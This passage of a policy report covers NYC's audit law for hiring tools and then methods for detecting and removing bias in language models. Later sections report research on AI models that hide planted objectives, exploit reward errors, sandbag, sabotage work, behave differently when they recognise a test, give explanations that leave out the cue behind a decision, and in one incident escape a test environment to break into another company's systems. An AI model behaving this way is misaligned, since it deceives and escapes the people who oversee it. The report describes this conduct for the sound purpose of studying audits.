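The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on the jobs pages of its website, with the source of the data and the figures for each group. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer need not offer one.

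The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Black women, but not age or disability. The law applies to employers and employment agencies, while the vendors that build most of the tools are usually outside the city's jurisdiction. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

An auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not be employed by or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The client still pays the auditor, as Meta paid Guidehouse.

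### The impact ratio

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that passes or rejects people, this is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. This is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a group, intended or not. A ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether illegal discrimination occurred.

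The ratio does not account for how many people in each group could do the job, so an auditor cannot tell from a low ratio alone whether the tool underrated qualified applicants. A paired test, which compares two applications that are identical except for the name, would help answer this, but the law does not require one.

Missing data can make the ratio misleading. In an example from the city's rule, a tool that screens CVs passes 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out another 250 people the tool assessed because their sex or race is unknown.

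*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives a formula for how far such gaps could move a result. Suppose *s* of a group's *a* known applicants passed, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate is between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*), if they all failed, and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*), if they all passed. The table applies the formula to the city's example, keeping the White selection rate fixed at 51.7%.

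| The 250 people left out | Black applicants' selection rate | Ratio to White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the rule | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| 38 are Black, and all 38 failed | 39.7% | 0.77 |
| All are Black, and all failed | 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All are Black, and all passed | 65.6% | 1.27 |

The last two rows are extremes that would hardly occur in practice. The second row is more plausible, since about 38 of the 250 would be Black if they resembled the other applicants. Adding just 22 uncounted Black applicants who failed would bring the ratio below 0.8.

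Small groups cause a different problem. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women pass, for a ratio of 0.789 against White men, the group with the highest pass rate. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish its size and selection rate. This keeps readers from drawing too much from one person's result, but the smallest groups often have no ratio.

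For tools that give scores, the median may be far from the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women for warehouse jobs, and half of each group score above the median, so the women's ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only people who score at least 65, and 20 men and 8 women do. The women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.4, which the audit does not have to report.

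### No pass mark and no duty to repair

The city's second example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's ratio is 0.33. An employer with these results may post them and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to change the model, the cut-off or the training data.

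Federal discrimination law still applies, so publishing poor audit results honestly is risky. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 complies with the city's law but also gives a potential plaintiff evidence in the form that federal investigators use. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) put the highest possible city fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a federal or private discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with poor results to keep them private and risk the fine.

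### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rule, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

New York City's law covers an employer that rejects every warehouse applicant who scores below 65 on a hiring tool. Another employer could use the same tool, give its score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, and fall outside the law, even if the tool is biased. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, and applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law does not apply.

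Part of this latitude came from lobbying. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. Those who knew how the law was drafted told them that AI vendors and large employers had pressed for a weaker definition. Civil-society groups asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The department kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

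Wright and colleagues measured the law's effect a few months after it came into force. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

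Wright and colleagues explain that these numbers do not prove mass disobedience, because an employer may have no published audit for legal or illegal reasons. It may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is outside the law, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it chose not to publish, or one that it posted where nobody could find it. It may also notify applicants by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Outsiders cannot tell these situations apart, a problem the researchers call "null compliance," so they can count employers that comply but not those that break the law.

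They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so shops and warehouses may behave differently.

### What the published audits contain

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, some of them shared with other customers of the same vendor. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. This evidence suggests that employers mostly publish good results, though Wright and colleagues could not prove it from the reports alone.

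The larger collection assembled by Gerchick and colleagues complicates this explanation, because many employers and vendors did publish unflattering numbers. The collection has 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that employers, vendors and auditors had published by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, though, so many audits can have one low ratio even when most are high.

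Missing data is a more serious concern. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed the worst about these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they made the more believable assumption that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors may use invented test data when real data are too scarce, and 16% of the reports were based on such data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the scores gave no information about the tool. Employers may also pool their data, so a company that contributes only a little can rely on an audit based mostly on other companies' applicants. Readers usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit.

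Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice, access depends on vendors, which the law does not bind. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the only adversary in the process and that getting the data took some aggression. The auditor also said it would be easy to pick rows of data that gave excellent results. Others said auditors often guessed race and sex from names, which the city prohibits. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women.

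### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The state auditors tested this system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with complaints about hiring tools (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

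Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. Applicants seldom know that a tool has rejected them, and even those who do cannot see whether the employer relied on its score enough for the law to apply. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers obey the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies from lists published by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and identified one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the public postings. They faulted the department for not using its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could catch an employer that had published nothing.

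The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training and help from the technology office. It also said it would check that employers repeat their audits every year and would use interviews and tool demonstrations in its investigations.

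It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations fully, though it might look into some. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, expect more consistent enforcement. That seems likely for employers that publish an audit, but an employer that publishes nothing still has little to fear unless someone complains.

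### Enforcement and amendment in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical capacity, and that Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Even so, the department does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144 by late 2026.

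The audit rules have not changed either. In July 2026 their official page, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still carried the 2023 version. The New York City Council has ordered a report on how algorithmic tools, including those the audits cover, affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

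### Whether disclosure can work alone

The argument for disclosure is that publicity can serve the same purpose as a required passing score. Applicants can avoid employers with poor figures and employers can look for fairer tools, which gives vendors a commercial reason to improve their products.

There is little evidence that applicants can use the audits to decide which tools to avoid. In the searches where the Cornell students found no audit, they clicked through 19 pages on average. The reports they did find explained so little that an applicant could hardly have used them. Applicants also can't compare a tool with human recruiters, because employers do not have to publish their recruiters' impact ratios. Someone who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.75 might be assessed by a recruiter with a worse one.

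The evidence about employers is more encouraging. One auditor likened clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from claiming they must have sent the wrong data to acceptance, but also said the law had got them thinking about responsible AI. Another said the audit document helped staff see that they could have a say in how their company used AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these hiring tools for jobs in New York. Vendors published five of the first 19 audits that researchers found, although they had no duty to do so and presumably saw some commercial value in it.

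Most of this testimony comes from people who sell audits or related advice, and none of it shows that hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare results over time but found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period, and the reports did not include version numbers that would show whether the vendor had changed the tool.

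The main objection to relying on disclosure is that it puts pressure only on employers that admit the law covers them, and those with the worst figures have the most reason to decide that it doesn't. Escaping the law by giving the score less weight could do some good if people then make more of the decision, but the employer may only have changed how it describes the process. People may also be no fairer than the tool. One commenter told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that recruiters scan a CV for ten seconds, decide by instinct and leave no record that anyone could audit.

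Wright and colleagues would prefer a law that covers any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and that sends every audit to a public repository. Some businesses already find the current law too burdensome. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, objected that the notice period of ten business days would slow the hiring of nurses. That complaint is reasonable, but the city could shorten the notice period and still cover more tools.

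Employers would still have an incentive to hide a bad result under a wider definition. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, and point out that employers who publish have no safe harbour, or legal protection. A minimum would give auditors and their clients more reason to choose convenient data, so the city would need to check the data itself. A safe harbour would encourage publication but could make it harder for rejected applicants to sue.

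Federal enforcement of the four-fifths rule may also be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement against unintentional discrimination conflicts with Title VII, the main US law on job discrimination. If federal agencies stop pursuing employers over low ratios, employers can publish the ratios at less risk but also have less reason to fix their tools.

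Other states have taken different approaches from New York's. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect, whether or not they have audited it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notice to applicants and employees but no audit. However, it lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers a legal reason to test their tools even if they never publish the results.

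## Finding and removing bias in a released language model

New York's audits compare how often a hiring tool selects each group, but they do not test whether the same applicant would do better under another name. An auditor can test this directly with a language model by submitting the same CV as many times as needed and changing only the name.

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants by sending each CV to a commercial language model, with a system prompt telling the model to act as a recruiter. The vendor wrote the prompt, another company trained the model, and the employer sees only the ranking. An auditor has to find out whether the ranking favours some groups. If it does, somebody has to correct the bias without breaking anything else that depends on the model.

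### Changing only the name

Economists have run paired tests on employers for decades, sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the candidate's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such tests on 14 language models, using names that Americans tend to associate with Black or White people. They gave each model a real US job posting and an invented candidate's profile, and had it output "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a telephone interview.

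Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer show no difference. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets an interview, *c* is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and *n* is the number of all pairs, then:

gap in interview rates = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953, *c* was 443 and *n* was 24,024, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. The difference between *b* and *c* was 510. If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly, and *b* and *c* would seldom differ by more than 75.

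A small audit could easily miss a gap of this size. With 400 pairs, the auditor would expect about 23 split decisions, 16 favouring the White-named candidate and 7 the Black-named one. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 9% of the time, so the vendor could plausibly dismiss the result.

### What realistic detail brought out

Early paired tests of language models usually supplied little more than a CV and a short instruction, and telling the model to ignore race and sex seemed to remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this still worked under conditions closer to real recruitment. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Then they added the employer's name, its location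 and a description of its culture from its careers page, all of which a real vendor's prompt might well contain.

With the bare prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models tested. When the prompt described a job at Meta, the gap in one of them, Mistral Small, rose to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every prompt included one of the four anti-bias instructions, and these figures are averages over all four. For some combinations of model, details and instruction, the gap reached 15 points.

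Every substantial gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the bias was about as large when they left it out. An auditor looking only for the historical pattern of discrimination against Black and female candidates would have missed this bias, although US law protects White and male applicants too.

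The bias disappeared when the commercial models had to reason step by step before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A vendor therefore can't assume that a prompt that passes an audit will still work after a client adds a paragraph about its organization.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signals changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. This is a problem for any rule that relies on a rejected applicant's right to an explanation, since the explanation may be plausible but omit what changed the decision.

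### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model instead of the prompt. A language model represents each piece of a CV as a long list of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers ran the model on texts that differed in the race or sex of the person described, and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks group membership. At every layer, the edit moves each representation along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

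*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original representation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length one), *v*·*u* is the representation's position along that direction, and *b* is now the midpoint. If texts about White candidates average 3 on this scale and texts about Black candidates average 1, the edit moves every text to 2 and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every condition tested, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the CVs contained no names and signalled race only through a college alumni network, such as the one for Morehouse, a historically Black college. On a standard test of general knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point, while two versions of Gemma 3 lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

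These results are much better than those from any of the instructions. But the method requires access to the model's internals while it runs, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to open models. The vendor in the example rents its model through an interface, so it could not use this method. The study also covered only two racial groups and two sexes, so the edit might work less well on age or disability. It might also work less well with a full job description, since the study mostly left out detailed ones.

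### When the name belongs to the user

An applicant may ask a chatbot for help with a CV before a recruiter sees it, and ChatGPT can remember its users' names. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues studied whether those names affected the answers of six OpenAI models in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They took the opening messages of real conversations, generated answers to each under different stored names, and had another language model judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the name is the same, they subtracted the cases that reversed the stereotype from those that matched it.

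The study found no significant difference in answer quality between men and women or between races. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Human raters largely agreed with the automated judge about gender but less so about race, so the low figures for racial stereotypes are less reliable.

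A small change in a prompt's wording can make such a result disappear. For example, when a user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, ChatGPT's mix of education and engineering projects varied with the user's name. The difference vanished when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

OpenAI ran this study on its own product, using private conversations that outsiders cannot obtain. A later paper, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), also casts doubt on using names alone. It reports that conclusions about a chatbot can change depending on which cue signals the user's group.

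In hiring, an auditor's verdict can also depend on which of the model's outputs they measure. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, each playing both a regular recruiter and a senior expert, estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1 to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men.

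In Gao and colleagues' test, by contrast, nearly every model from 2024 or later favoured women for interviews or treated the sexes alike. So a tool could pass an audit of interview decisions and still recommend lower pay for women.

The salary result is harder to interpret because the male and female CVs differed in more than names and pronouns. The men's CVs used words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing the regular recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert. The wording had an effect in every case. A model that estimates a higher salary for a "decisive" candidate is not responding to sex directly, but the result is similar if people tend to describe women with words like "empathetic".

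### What access an auditor needs

A paired test is a black-box audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as the usual level for outside evaluators. A regulator that investigates after an incident typically has only black-box access too, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), and needs the company's cooperation to see more.

"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but the term has two meanings. *AI Forensics* uses it for access to the records of the product in use, such as logs and system prompts, but not to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of those internals. If an agency orders grey-box access without defining it, the vendor could hand over either its prompts or a file of neural activations, and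 only the prompts would show what the vendor told the model to look for.

In 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued that black-box access should be the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors also need the model's internals and development records. The two positions are compatible, but neither paper says how much an auditor gains from each additional level of access.

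In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and measured how much they gained from more queries and from seeing inside the model. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, if the auditor had enough computing capacity to use them. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the auditor mainly needs more of them.

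Detecting a dishonest company required much more access. In another test, the company sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. An auditor who saw only the final yes or no could do no better than guess, no matter how many queries they made. Access to the underlying score and the internal layers improved detection substantially. Goyal and colleagues used tiny classifiers with five inputs for both tests, so the exact figures won't apply to a language model, but the reasoning probably does. An auditor of the hiring tool can measure a gap from outside but needs logs or access to the model's internals to confirm that the vendor's results came from the real product.

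Companies often decide what outsiders may see. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot, and recalls that social media companies gave researchers data and later cut them off. Companies may keep this control even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

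### Searching for an objective planted in a model

Bias by race or sex is relatively easy to look for, because the auditor knows which names to swap. But a model may also have a leaning that nobody has thought to test for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately created such a model. They trained it to give whatever answers it expected the grading programs used in training to reward, including answers that exploited those programs' errors, and to keep this objective secret. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it.

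Three teams with access to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model from outside, and failed. Only one team had such limited access, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of access from that team's skill or luck.

Later experiments replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat the search many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings solved it in 42%. One agent solved it after the model oddly advised a traveller to Switzerland to pack bottled water. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success, which supports the original result.

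In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a different result from a larger test. They planted one of 14 behaviours, including flattery and hostility to AI regulation, in each of 56 models, which mostly denied the behaviour when asked. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the target model's internals, by having another model write many varied openings for the target to complete. Tools that read or altered the target's internals helped the agent with some models and made it less successful with others.

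The agent's limitations explain part of the difference. It sometimes received relevant evidence from inside a model but failed to interpret it, where human experts might have succeeded. It also had no access to the training data, which had helped the teams in 2025. The successful black-box tools prompted the models outside the ordinary chat format, which commercial services often do not allow. A regulator negotiating for access should therefore ask for training data and flexible ways to query the model before it asks for the model's internals, which its staff may be unable to interpret.

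A model that conceals its abilities is even harder to audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. At first, the auditors classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three innocent models, partly because the opposing team had given those models distracting habits such as double negatives. After they were allowed to train the models, the auditors classified two correctly. A regulator that acted on such an audit could punish a company for a harmless quirk.

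Audits work better when the model hasn't been trained to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic. A researcher assisted by an AI agent distinguished them from two models without this training within two hours. The agent's own summary flagged only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them. An average over thousands of CVs could likewise hide a strong bias in one occupation, so auditors of hiring tools have good reason to read individual cases.

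### Why an audit dates quickly

An audit describes one model, with one prompt, at one time, and Gao and colleagues show how quickly its result can become outdated. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points in 2023. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap. None of the 13 newer models in the study significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The researchers attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

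A vendor that corrected its tool for the bias present in 2023 could have made the tool more biased in 2024. If the vendor's software always calls the latest version of a hosted model, the model may also change without the vendor choosing to change it. New York lets an employer rely on an audit for a year, which is long enough for several models to be released and replaced.

The test should be repeated whenever the model, the prompt or the cut-off changes, with a record of which version produced each result. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, by Raman, Shen and colleagues, likewise calls for evaluation before and after release, using both real and artificial data. Repeating a paired test takes little work once someone has prepared the CVs. But a test that stays the same for years becomes easier for a vendor to prepare for, and perhaps easier for a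 model to recognise.

### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic reported signs of this in 43% of conversations in its automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. It counted only conversations in which the model's internal states linked the recognition to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimated how much, or in which direction, this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a regulator cannot correct the audit's results for the effect.

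Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that keep cheating even when the test is obvious.

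Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a substantial effect, improving its performance if the description was correct and worsening it if the description was wrong. This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

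If a paired hiring test uses thin CVs and stereotyped names, a model might identify it as a test for discrimination and rate the candidates more evenly than it would in real use. This could partly explain why Karvonen and Marks found bias only after adding realistic detail, though they did not test this explanation. Auditors can reduce the risk of detection by taking real past applications, changing the names and sending them through the live product among ordinary traffic.

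Regulators cannot yet rely on a standard measure of whether this has worked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that how models rank at spotting tests can depend on which model wrote the examples of ordinary use.

### Ways to revise a released model

Once an auditor has found a bias, the possible corrections differ in how deeply they change the model, how long they last and what else they affect.

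| Method | What it changes | How long it lasts | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Instructions only | Until the next edit; may fail in a new context | Unplanned shifts in other answers |
| Filter | What reaches the model or the user | While someone keeps it switched on | Loses useful information; misses indirect clues |
| Further training | The model's weights | Later training may weaken it | Other behaviour may shift |
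| Internal editing | Representations while the model runs | While the edit is active; each new model needs its own | Some loss of general ability |
| Unlearning | Weights linked to chosen material | Further training may restore the material | Loss of related knowledge |
| Withdrawal | Access to the whole model | Permanent, except for copies held elsewhere | Users lose everything the model did |

The vendor can change the prompt immediately, as xAI has repeatedly done with its chatbot Grok, but results from Karvonen and Marks suggest this is a weak remedy for bias in hiring. A filter that removes names before the model reads the CV goes further, and a regulator can check it easily. It still leaves clues such as colleges, clubs and turns of phrase, and removing those too would remove some information that an employer legitimately wants.

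Further training has a better record. Eloundou and colleagues found that stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer in OpenAI's finished models than in the same models before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to design extra training against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' general ability. However, Anthropic says the work did not test whether these gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Developers keep training their models, so a regulator would want the paired test repeated after each round.

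Internal editing may suit a vendor that runs an open model on its own machines. The edit leaves the weights unchanged, so the vendor can easily reverse it if it does damage, but can just as easily switch it off after an audit. A log of the settings in use would let an inspector check whether the edit had stayed on.

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Retraining the model from scratch without that material is certain to work but costs about as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model performs badly on the chosen subject, but they may only hide the information. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other facts from the same set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Taylor and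 colleagues warn that shallow unlearning can also leave a model that conceals an ability it still has.

Unlearning works better for removing a dangerous recipe or a person's private data than for removing bias, because bias is not a set of facts that someone could delete. A model needs to know that Morehouse is a historically Black college to answer questions about American history, but the same knowledge lets it guess an applicant's race. Similarly, Raman and colleagues write that a model stripped of racially discriminatory language may become useless for finding old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home. They conclude that nobody can "debias" a general-purpose model, because whether an association does harm depends on how it is used.

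A developer could prepare for removal before releasing a model. In July 2026, Anthropic described a method that confines knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules, which the developer can then switch on or off. This might make later removal much cleaner, but the developer has to use the method during the original training, so it can't help with models already in use.

### Rite Aid and the deletion of models

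Withdrawal is the bluntest of these remedies, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered a strong version of it in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of past shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The system compared shoppers with a database of tens of thousands of people, many of whose pictures came from security cameras or employees' phones. When it found a match, it alerted staff, who might then follow or search the shopper, order them to leave, or call the police.

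The FTC alleged in December 2023 that Rite Aid's face recognition system had produced thousands of false matches. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, more stores than one person could have visited in that time. False alerts were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where White residents were. The choice of stores made this worse, because about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in mainly White areas but about 60% of those with face recognition were not. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor tracked its mistakes. The company disputed the allegations and said it had only run a pilot programme, which it had ended more than three years earlier.

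The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The company had to delete the pictures it had collected and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and tell other companies that had received the pictures to do the same. Rite Aid paid no fine. The ban mattered more to shoppers than the deletion, because a company that loses only its models can buy new ones. The deletion kept Rite Aid from profiting later from pictures it should not have used.

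This remedy suited the case. The system had one main purpose, and the harm came from it. Rite Aid knew which pictures it had collected and could trace what it had made from them. Shoppers lost nothing they depended on when the alerts stopped, and the stores could go back to using security guards.

The language model behind the hiring tool may also help doctors summarise notes and programmers fix code, so deleting it because of biased rankings would harm thousands of businesses that never used the tool. The bias comes from associations spread across an enormous body of text, so nobody can trace it to a particular set of files. Training a replacement would take months and a great deal of money, and the bias could well return if the developer used similar text. If people have already downloaded the model, the regulator can remove only the copies whose holders it can find and compel to delete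 them.

Leaving a shared model alone also has a downside. If many employers use the same one, it may reject the same applicant again and again. Raman and colleagues also see this problem across jobs, education and housing. Gao and colleagues note that nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use screening software from one vendor, Workday. After a federal judge's ruling in June 2026, Workday must face a class action over alleged discrimination.

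A narrower order could deal with much of this. A regulator could forbid the vendor from using the model to rank applicants until the model passes a paired test on real applications, and require the vendor to delete any version it trained further on tainted hiring records. The vendor controls both its use of the model and those versions, much as Rite Aid controlled its pictures, and doctors and programmers would keep their tools. To enforce this order, the regulator would need to know which products run on which model. Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose this, at least to regulators or auditors.

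## ChatGPT in Europe, from Italy's suspension to EU supervision

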